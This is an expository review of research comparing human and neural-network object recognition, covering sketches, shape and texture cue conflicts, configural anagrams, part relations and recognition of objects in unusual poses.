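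The networks behaved somewhat like people. They also did better on more detailed sketches, and their answers varied more on sparse ones. But on all three measures, even the best network agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. CLIP, the only one of the 17 networks trained on images with captions, was among the most accurate and the closest to people.

The same study also tested sketches drawn by a program, CLIPasso, which starts from a photo and adjusts a fixed number of pen strokes until CLIP's internal activity for the sketch is as close as possible to its activity for the photo. The result shows which lines are enough to make a sketch resemble the photo for CLIP. People recognised these sketches about as well as human ones with a comparable amount of detail. With 32 strokes, CLIPasso's sketches also suggested much the same range of objects to viewers as human sketches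 did, but with only four strokes the meanings diverged. This suggests that the program and people select different lines when they can use only a few.

### Newer vision-language models

The scores of VGG-16 and most of the SEVA networks are now out of date. Models trained on images and text from the web recognise many sketches without special preparation. Park and colleagues ran such models on six of the SEVA classes and recorded the probability they gave to the correct name. It averaged 0.17 for four-second sketches, 0.37 for eight seconds, 0.64 for sixteen and 0.75 for thirty-two. Six classes is a small sample, but the models had no final layer fitted to sketches, so the result is better evidence than the original SEVA scores of what models can do without such fitting.

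Other collections give quite different figures. The average probability for the correct name was 0.62 on TU-Berlin and 0.29 on drawings from the online game Quick, Draw! Many of the game's drawings are unfinished because players have 20 seconds to draw a given word and the round ends as soon as a network guesses it.

Chat models can usually also identify the individual parts of a sketch. Park and colleagues asked nine models whether parts such as a zebra's stripes were present in a drawing, and compared the answers with those of human annotators. GPT-4o was right 85.5% of the time and the best open model, Molmo, 81.2%. Molmo found 95% of the parts that were there, but it also reported many that were not. A model that has recognised a zebra may report stripes because zebras have them, even if the drawing shows none. GPT-4o had an advantage because the collection contains only sketches that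 it had already captioned correctly.

Locating an object's parts is harder. Utintu and colleagues examined where a vision-language model's attention falls when it is asked for a part of an object, first with photos and then with increasingly sparse sketches. As the sketches became sparser, the attention fell in the wrong place more often but stayed nearly as concentrated. Gupta and colleagues report that their model O3SLM, trained on sketches together with photos and text, did far better than existing models at finding and counting sketched objects.

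These tests lag behind the technology. The commercial models in Utintu and colleagues' October 2026 paper were GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each from the smallest and cheapest tier of its family. Their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do with a sketch, and those models may no longer have the weaknesses found in older or smaller ones.

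### Generalisation or exposure

These successes are weaker evidence of generalisation if the models trained on many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated how many there are in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train models like CLIP. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural images, renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and so on) or ambiguous, then used most of these labels to train programs to sort the other 200 million. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection and probably about 14%, compared with about 1% of ImageNet.

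To build a training set without drawings, the researchers kept only the 57 million images that the sorting program classified as natural with high confidence. They also cleaned the test sets, because the usual ones contain some images of the wrong type. For example, 49 of the 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch pictures they checked by hand were natural images.

The photo-only CLIP model described earlier, which scored 17.8% on renditions, was trained on this set. A comparison model, trained on 57 million images picked at random from the web collection, scored 39.6%, although renditions made up only about 8 to 14% of its training set. On natural images the comparison model did slightly worse than the photo-only model, with 37.0% against 39.7%, so the photo-only model's poor score on renditions did not come from a general weakness.

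More photographs do not seem to solve the problem. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photo-only model reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random web images on most of the rendition tests. But the more natural images a model was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given score, which fits with how quickly VGG-16 learned from 51,000 drawings.

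This result overturned an earlier one that had looked like proof of real generalisation. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and others removed from the training data all images that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy barely fell. The sorting programs later showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model still had millions of drawings to learn from.

Someone who has seen sketches of dogs but never of cats has learned something about sketches, and may be able to apply it to cats. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP models can do the same. All the models had seen photographs of every class, and all were tested on sketches of the same group of classes. They differed only in the other pictures in their training sets.

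| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the list of answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of things not on the list of answers | 27.1% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All of these styles, and sketches of things not on the list | 36.9% |
| All of these styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

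Oddly, the sketches of other classes in the second row did not help at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches show dogs and teapots, the model learns to answer "dog" or "teapot" for any sketch, even one of a cat. Accuracy rose when the training sketches showed only things that were not possible answers in the test, so that the shortcut did no harm.

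CLIP does generalise by this measure. Training on other styles of art and sketches of unrelated things closed about 70% of the gap between a model trained only on photographs and one trained on sketches of the tested classes. The training sets were small, roughly half a million to 10 million images, but the pattern was the same at each size the researchers tried.

Quick, Draw! doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised new doodles of those classes 50.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 1.7% for classes it had seen only in photographs and other kinds of art. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's middle layers processed doodles differently from all other pictures, even after a change in the captions had brought the final embeddings closer together. VGG-16 showed the opposite pattern, processing drawings and photographs similarly in its middle layers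 but differently near the end. Either kind of split seems to be enough to prevent a network from applying what it has learned about a class to drawings of it.

These networks therefore learn rather little about drawings from photographs alone, but a network can recognise a drawing of a cat without having been trained on drawings of cats.

### People also grow up with pictures

Human viewers have had practice with drawings too. The adults who scored 96% on Singer and colleagues' drawings all lived in the United States, where cartoons and road signs are common.

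Drawings follow conventions that viewers can learn. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion Quick, Draw! sketches from 236 countries and territories. People tended to draw each thing in a few standard ways, typically two. Pizza, for example, was either a slice or a whole pie. Grouping countries by how similarly people drew produced recognisable regions, such as South America and the English-speaking countries. A viewer who knows the local conventions has an advantage that has little to do with knowing what the object looks like. The study did not test recognition, so it doesn't show how large that advantage is.

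The best test of whether people must learn to recognise pictures would be a person who has never seen one. In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (1962), the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks described a child who came close. Until the age of 19 months, he saw almost no pictures and learned words only from real objects and toys. When he was then shown line drawings and photographs of familiar things, he could name most of them.

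This is one child, and the pictures showed a few very familiar objects, so the result can't be compared with a score on 1,000 classes. But it is evidence against the idea that people's ability to recognise drawings comes entirely from practice with them, and it is hard to explain if drawings are purely a matter of convention. The child had also handled objects, walked around them and watched them move, while the photo-only CLIP model was trained on 57 million separate still images. If he was better prepared for drawings, that experience may be the reason just as easily as a different notion of similarity.

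## Shape and texture experiments

A drawing of an animal has no fur texture, no shading and usually no background, so when a network misclassifies one, the error can't be traced to any one missing cue. Other experimenters therefore separated the cues, either by using pictures whose shape and texture matched different categories or by weakening one cue and leaving the rest unchanged.

Before these experiments, many researchers thought that networks recognise objects by shape, much as people do. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small variations in shape and account for human shape judgements on several standard sets of stimuli. Their networks also correctly named about 40% of objects drawn as silhouettes, which would be hard without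 some information about shape.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, on pictures that people name easily. In the first experiment, they filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. Its first choice for an aeroplane covered in otter fur was "hatchet", followed by "nail" and "hook".

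When only the probabilities of the two relevant labels were compared, texture beat shape for 23 pictures and lost for 17. Shape won for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarizes the experiment as showing that the networks went by texture when the two cues conflicted, but the results are less clear-cut than that.

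The next experiments tested VGG-19 on pictures without the objects' usual texture. The network had the correct label among its first five choices for two of 20 glass figurines and two of 40 outline drawings. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the outlines, perhaps because photos of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. It did much better on black silhouettes, with 20 out of 40 correct. But the score fell to nine when the experimenters coloured the same silhouettes red, and to seven with white figures on black, even though the shapes were unchanged.

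Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 recognised silhouettes by short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and ignored how these fit together. They took six silhouettes that the network could recognise and made two altered versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. The other kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge.

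| | People, after one second's viewing | VGG-19, correct label in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edge | 92% | 0 of 6 |

Six pictures is a small sample, and the scoring favoured the network, which had five guesses while people wrote down one name. The extra guesses can't explain the reversal, though, because the network also had five for each sawtooth picture and got none of the pictures right. A stronger objection is that the sawtooth edge added a misleading cue as well as removing a useful one, since VGG-19 often labelled these pictures as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. Rearranging the parts also had some effect on VGG-19, which gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact.

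### Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) published the best-known experiment on this question at about the same time, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their most famous example, they repainted a photo of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original photo "tabby" with a probability of 0.71 and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with a probability of 0.64.

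The experimenters started with 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, across 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The experimenters kept only pictures that all four of their networks recognised, so failure to recognise the originals could not explain a network's answer to a mixed image. They then made 1,280 mixed images, 1,200 of which combined two different categories.

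People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The experimenters sorted the answers into those that matched the shape, those that matched the texture and those that matched neither, and calculated the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

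| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape bias formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Suppose one observer classifies 75 of 100 images by shape and 25 by texture. Another classifies three by shape and one by texture, and gives answers that match neither for the other 96. Both have a shape bias of 75%. The score therefore measures which cue an observer favours, but not how well the observer can use either. This matters because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, both people and networks found a substantial share of the mixed images hard to recognise.

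In one control experiment, the experimenters asked people to ignore the texture, and the answers hardly changed. When they asked people to ignore the shape, people still often chose it. In the terms of the generalised context model, people could not move all of their attention weight from shape to texture even when they tried. A second control experiment used silhouettes filled with a texture, like those of Baker and colleagues. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly, which fits with Baker and colleagues' nearly even split. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the images combine shape and texture.

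Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Results from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that use only small squares of the image, support this. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its first five for 70% of ImageNet's photographs. The researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. The BagNet reached only 10% on this collection. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79%, and its shape bias on the mixed images rose from 22% to 81%.

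The architecture was the same before and after the change in training, so the texture bias came from what the network had learned. This counts against the broader sceptical argument that the whole approach to computer vision is at fault. Other changes to training, such as blurring the pictures, also raise the score.

A more recent experiment suggests that people still classify some kinds of pictures better than networks do. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues made 120,000 images of three-dimensional models with substituted textures, seen from many angles, with and without shading. People classified these objects much better than the several networks the researchers tested.

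### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the mixed images. One is that style transfer copies colours and small pieces of contour as well as texture, so a network that answers "chair" to a boat painted with chairs may be recognising parts of chairs. This objection seems to apply especially to the "textures" made of many bottles or clocks, because each contains dozens of small but complete objects.

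They also object that style transfer paints the texture over the entire picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN that adds up evidence from the whole image will therefore get more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) support this objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. When they removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, shape bias rose substantially across their 86 models, without any change to the models. The rise was about as large as that from training on repainted pictures.

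The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on icons, small silhouettes of the objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. The control in which people tried to go by texture can't rule this out, because it used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but they didn't repeat the test with mixed images, so we don't know how much of the 95.9% is due to the icons. The icons alone seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

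Burgert and colleagues also object more generally that the conflict test shows which cue an observer prefers, whereas they wanted to know which cues it needs. When two cues conflict, the observer may follow the more conspicuous one even if it could do perfectly well without that cue.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

The researchers weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, removed colour by turning the pictures grey, and disrupted shape by cutting the pictures into squares and shuffling them. Nine large squares disrupt the overall ("global") shape, and 36 small ones also break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photo. The figures below are the percentages of their original accuracy that people and networks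 kept.

| | Colour removed | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92 | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 95 | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 97 | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| ViT | 98 | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP | 98 | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth, but cutting the pictures into small pieces reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape.

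Local shape and texture are easy to confuse because both are visible through a small window. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, so any patch of a cat's fur will do. A local shape is a particular part, such as a pointed ear, and there are only two of those on a cat. The difference shows up when one damages the picture in different ways. Three imaginary observers, each using only one cue, would do as follows:

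| Observer uses only | Fur smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Local shape | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Global shape | succeeds | fails | fails |

ResNet-50 is closest to the second observer. Several older findings fit both observers equally well. A BagNet's small squares can contain bits of contour, and the pieces of Piekniewski's cut-up cat photo were large enough to show more than fur.

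The comparison between the two cues is not quite fair, however, because the tests removed more shape than texture. By the paper's measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in the pictures, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Burgert and colleagues found similar patterns with a blur that removes more texture, but blurring also damages contours.

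Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. To test the effect of these edges alone, the researchers drew the edges of shuffled squares onto intact photos. With a grid of 64 squares, the lines reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while real shuffling reduced it to 0.07, so the lines explain a good part of the drop but not all of it. Modern training recipes often cut out or replace patches of the training images, so the newer networks may have had some training relevant to this test.

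The scoring rule also affects the comparison between networks and people. A network's answer counted only if its probability for the category was above 0.5, whereas people chose a word. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy with 36 squares, almost the same as people. The basic ResNet-50 still kept only 36%.

These results are compatible with the earlier shape-bias scores, because a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still manage without much texture when it doesn't. The results also agree with Baker and colleagues, who concluded in 2018 that networks use local contours. Burgert and colleagues refute the idea that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture. In their other tests, networks with the same ResNet-50 design depended more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained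 on medical ones.

The experiment is much less informative about global shape. People kept 97% of their accuracy when nine squares were shuffled, presumably because a cat's face is still recognisable in the wrong corner. This suggests that people don't need global shape to recognise a photo either. Testing whether an observer can use global shape requires pictures in which no other cue helps.

### Two objects from the same pieces

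Nicholas Baker and James Elder made an early attempt at such pictures by cutting silhouettes in half horizontally, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that none of their networks accurately predicted people's judgements from trial to trial, and that changes meant to make networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method fails for symmetrical objects, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

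Doshi and colleagues built their own test from visual anagrams. For example, the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, produces both pictures at once. At each step, the program calculates one correction that makes the picture more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies the two together. They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal, including cats.

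An observer gets a point only for naming both pictures of a pair correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct ÷ all pairs

Guessing among nine animals gives a score of 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. An observer that ignores how the pieces are arranged has to give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it scores zero even if it names half of all the pictures correctly. Unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise just because an observer gets worse at using texture.

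The 86 models ranged from almost no configural ability to nearly human scores.

| Model | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a ViT trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision-language model similar to CLIP | 77.8% |

The BagNets' low scores suggest that the joins between neighbouring pieces don't reveal the answer, since a network that sees only small areas could use them. The most striking contrast is between the two ViT-B/16 models, which have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% for the supervised model and 75.0% for SigLIP). A network's ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses the arrangement of parts.

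It's harder to tell how much of SigLIP's lead comes from greater sensitivity to arrangement. The researchers asked the generator to make the anagrams as paintings in black paint on a grey background, and such pictures are far more common on the web than in ImageNet. A network that can't recognise a painted wolf will lose the point however sensitive it is to arrangement. A fairer comparison would first check that each model can name ordinary paintings in the same style.

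Doshi and colleagues also tested whether known ways of raising shape bias improve the configural score. They tried training on repainted pictures, training on images with small changes designed to mislead the network, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. All three raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

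Across all the models, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, but the configural score better predicted other abilities. Its correlation with resistance to visual noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with reliance on the object rather than its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

To see how a high-scoring model does the task, the researchers restricted DINOv2's attention, the exchange of information between image patches. The patches form a 16 by 16 grid, so one piece of an anagram is four to five patches wide. In a chosen layer, the researchers let patches attend either only to others within one or two steps or only to those further away.

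Restricting DINOv2's attention to near neighbours sharply reduced its configural score, especially in the middle layers, while blocking attention to near neighbours made almost no difference. Losing distant information mattered less for the supervised ViT-B/16, which scores much lower on anagrams. DINOv2 therefore seems to recognise the anagrams by combining information across different pieces, mostly in its middle layers.

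In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues measured how close the embeddings were for pictures of different animals made of the same pieces, such as a wolf and an elephant, and for pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another vision-language model, which scored 77.8%, pictures with the same pieces were closer together. By the last layers, pictures of the same animal were closer, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces were closer in every layer.

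This is one of the clearest examples of what the critics meant, and it doesn't depend on which label the network assigns. It applies only to some networks.

### Relations between parts

A network could use the arrangement of parts without representing it as people do. People seem to care particularly about relations such as "above" and "beside". Suppose a short bar joins a long upright bar one centimetre above its middle. Moving the short bar up two centimetres keeps it above the middle, but moving it down the same distance puts it below the middle and so changes the relation.

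*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, describes an experiment in which people learned a small set of artificial figures and then saw altered versions. They were much more likely to mistake an altered figure for the original if the relations between its parts had stayed the same. Two standard CNNs treated the altered figures as equally similar to the original whether or not those relations had changed.

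Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, used such tests to examine where the human sensitivity to relations comes from. They found that CNNs trained on large sets of objects had not acquired it. This is evidence against the explanation that relations are so useful for telling objects apart that any system learning to classify objects will pick them up. In *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues accept that a shape bias is desirable in a model of human vision, but argue that people and CNNs represent shape differently.

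The difference can also affect how people and networks label pictures. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a test in which people and a network learn new categories that depend on how parts are arranged, without being told the rule. They seem to do equally well until the experimenter keeps the same parts but reverses their arrangement, so that what was above is now below. People then change their answer, but the network does not.

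The best reply is that CNNs can learn how features are arranged when their training makes this useful. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) trained a network that could detect only features within small areas of a picture, then froze it. It output a map of the features it found and their positions. A second network took this map as input and could combine information from the whole picture. The researchers left the features in place in one version and scrambled their positions in another. Scrambling the map rather than the picture avoids the artificial edges that affected Burgert and colleagues' test.

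Scrambling the feature map made a large difference to CNNs trained on a collection of 75,471 sketches, which indicates that they use the arrangement of features. When the first network saw only very small areas, adding the second improved recognition of sketches greatly if the features were in place and much less if they were scrambled. A second network that could not combine different positions hardly helped. Scrambling the features only during testing also severely impaired recognition of sketches, but it impaired recognition of colour photos of animals only slightly.

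Farahat and colleagues concluded that a CNN's use of arrangement depends on what it has to recognise, and differs even between ImageNet classes. This fits the rest of the evidence on drawings. A photo of a leopard can be recognised from its coat, so training on photos does little to make a network learn where the legs go, while a sketch has only lines and their positions. Farahat and colleagues also found that the networks learned arrangements only up to an intermediate scale, not the shape of the whole object.

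The reply shows that CNNs can learn how parts are arranged. It does not refute Malhotra and colleagues' narrower finding, because a network can be sensitive to position without treating a change from "above" to "below" as special. Similarly, the models that do best on the anagrams must use the arrangement of the pieces to tell the wolf from the elephant, but they could do so by recording where each piece is, without representing the relations that people notice.

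## Recognising objects from unusual viewpoints

A cat seen from an unusual viewpoint, such as from below, still has its fur and colours, but its outline is unfamiliar and some of its parts are hidden. This is roughly the opposite of a line drawing, which keeps an object's outline but leaves out its surface texture and colour. Harris (2024), in *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, divides psychologists' theories of how people recognise objects from such viewpoints into two groups, one based on parts and the other on remembered views.

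### Parts or stored views

According to structural-description theories, people store an object as a set of parts and the relations between them. In the psychologist Irving Biederman's version, the parts are 36 simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cones and cylinders. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle at its side, and this description fits it from most angles. The theory predicts that a new viewpoint does not make recognition harder as long as the same parts are visible in the same relations. Recognition should be harder when a part is hidden, or when the picture is turned on its side so that a part that was above another is now beside it.

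Other psychologists think that people store views of an object from particular angles, and recognise it from a new angle by matching the new view to a stored one. One proposed method is mental rotation, in which the viewer imagines the object turning until the views match. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic evidence. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two images and asked whether the objects in them were the same. The time people needed to answer rose linearly with the angle between the objects.

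Another proposed method is interpolation. As *Renewing the respect for similarity* explains, a system can represent any view of an object by its similarity to a handful of remembered views. This is much like the generalised context model, with views in place of stored examples:

support for the object = Σₖ exp(−c × angle between the new view and stored view k)

Suppose someone has stored a cat at 0° and at 60°, and c is 0.03 per degree.

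| New view | Angles to the stored views | Support for "this cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° and 60° | 1.17 |
| 30° | 30° and 30° | 0.81 |
| 90° | 90° and 30° | 0.47 |
| 180° | 180° and 120° | 0.03 |

The views at 30° and 90° are equally far from the nearest stored view, so a person who mentally rotates to the nearest one should find them equally hard to recognise. Interpolation gives much more support to the view that lies between two stored ones.

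People take longer to name most objects the further they are turned from upright. *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing* repeats a warning by the psychologist John Hummel that this slowdown doesn't reveal how people represent objects, even though it looks like evidence for stored views. Harris suggests that people recognise the object quickly whatever its orientation, then need extra time to work out which way up it is. In one experiment, people named an upright object just after seeing a brief picture they had been told to ignore. They were faster if the picture showed the same object and lasted more than 70 milliseconds, and the picture's orientation made no difference. When they had to name the turned pictures instead, they took longer as the angle grew.

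### Familiar objects in strange poses

Networks had serious trouble with unusual viewpoints in the late 2010s. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that a driver might meet, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, classified 83% of the images correctly when the objects stood upright at moderate distances. In random poses, it classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time.

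That well-known figure combines the effects of rotation, position and distance from the camera, because a "pose" in this study included all three. The correct answers came mostly from poses close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues judged many of the misclassified images recognisable to people, but they didn't measure how many of the images people could name.

They also started from random poses that the network got right and changed one thing at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to produce a wrong label. The network was right about so few poses that many of these starting points were probably near the limit of what it could recognise. The result therefore doesn't mean that a bus seen from the front becomes unrecognisable after a turn of 10 degrees.

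In the most informative experiment, the researchers tried to fix the problem by adding images of the 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training set. The network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven new objects it was still 89.2%. The network had learned what those objects look like from all sides, but almost none of this carried over to other objects, even ones from the same classes. A learner that only stores views would behave in much the same way.

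To separate the effect of rotation from that of distance, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 objects at a fixed distance and turned each about one axis at a time. All 38 networks did worse on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, and did worst at about 90°. The drop depended little on whether a network was a CNN or a ViT, or on whether it had learned from labels. It depended more on the size of the training set, and was smallest for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a CNN trained on 300 million images.

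The study also helps to explain how Alcorn and colleagues' figure could be so low. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes and changed their size as well, accuracy was close to what one gets by multiplying:

P(correct when turned and resized) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

A network that is right 60% of the time after either change alone would be right only about 36% of the time after both.

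The networks had much less trouble with real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from videos that people made while walking around ordinary objects. The networks' average accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on these images than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly equally well on both. Walking around a bench doesn't show it from underneath, so the videos probably contain few of the views that were hardest in the rendered images. Still, the results suggest that everyday changes of viewpoint were already a minor problem for the best networks of 2022.

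### People and networks on the same rotated objects

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) added the human comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They took 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet's classes, each of which looks different from different sides and has a clear upright position. They rendered each object in 180 random orientations and ran the images through EfficientNet-L2, the best network from Abbas and Deny's study. For each object they kept an upright image, a rotated image that EfficientNet labelled correctly and, if there was one, a rotated image that it labelled incorrectly. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the test has 147 images, 96 of them rotated.

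Observers chose between two names for each image, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had given a high score. Half of the 24 observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Flickering coloured squares then appeared for half a second to interrupt further processing of the image. Everyone then saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer.

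The researchers excluded EfficientNet and tested five other vision-only networks, taking the higher-scoring of the two labels as each network's answer. They gave chat models the same choice in writing.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision-only networks, average of five | 99.6% | 67.1% |
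| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing gives a score of 50%, so the gap in recognition between unhurried people and most networks is larger than the gap in their scores. An observer who recognised 40% of the objects and guessed the rest would score 70%, about the same as SWAG. The five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the images was not the main problem.

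The choice of images could have favoured people. Nearly half of the rotated images were included because EfficientNet had mislabelled them, and the wrong answer offered was EfficientNet's incorrect label. Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People were almost perfect on these, while SWAG scored 82% and the five networks averaged 80.0%. On the images that EfficientNet had mislabelled, the networks averaged 54.2%.

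This check shows that the gap is real, since images that one network already recognised should, if anything, be easier for other networks. But the selection of images makes the gap look bigger. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, but its failures make up 47% of the rotated images. If they made up only 14.5%, the networks' average would rise from 67% to about 76%.

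Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of unhurried people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. Ollikka and colleagues could not explain why. The 3D models came from a public website, so they may have been in Gemini's training data, about which Google has published little. Part of the explanation may also be that a chat model can compare each of the two names with the image, as a person can, while a vision-only network computes its scores without receiving the two names. This can't be the full explanation, because the GPT-4 and Claude models could also make that comparison and did much worse.

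These chat models date from 2024, and results on such images for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find. Repeating this particular test would reveal little, because Gemini 1.5 already scored almost perfectly.

### What people do with more time

At 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects was close to the networks' average. One explanation is that in such a brief glance, signals from the eye pass only once through the visual areas of the brain. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, before later areas begin sending signals back to earlier ones. The flickering squares may cut off this feedback. The five vision-only networks have no such feedback, and they do the same amount of computation for an easy image as for a hard one.

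The extra time may also let people gather more information from a noisy signal. Eye movements could help, but they probably come too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

The further rise from 88.4% to 98.9% without a time limit is harder to interpret because two other things also changed. People had already seen every image once, and the two names were now on the screen with the image. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse had a negligible effect. Having the names in view may have mattered more, since people could look for features that fit one name but not the other.

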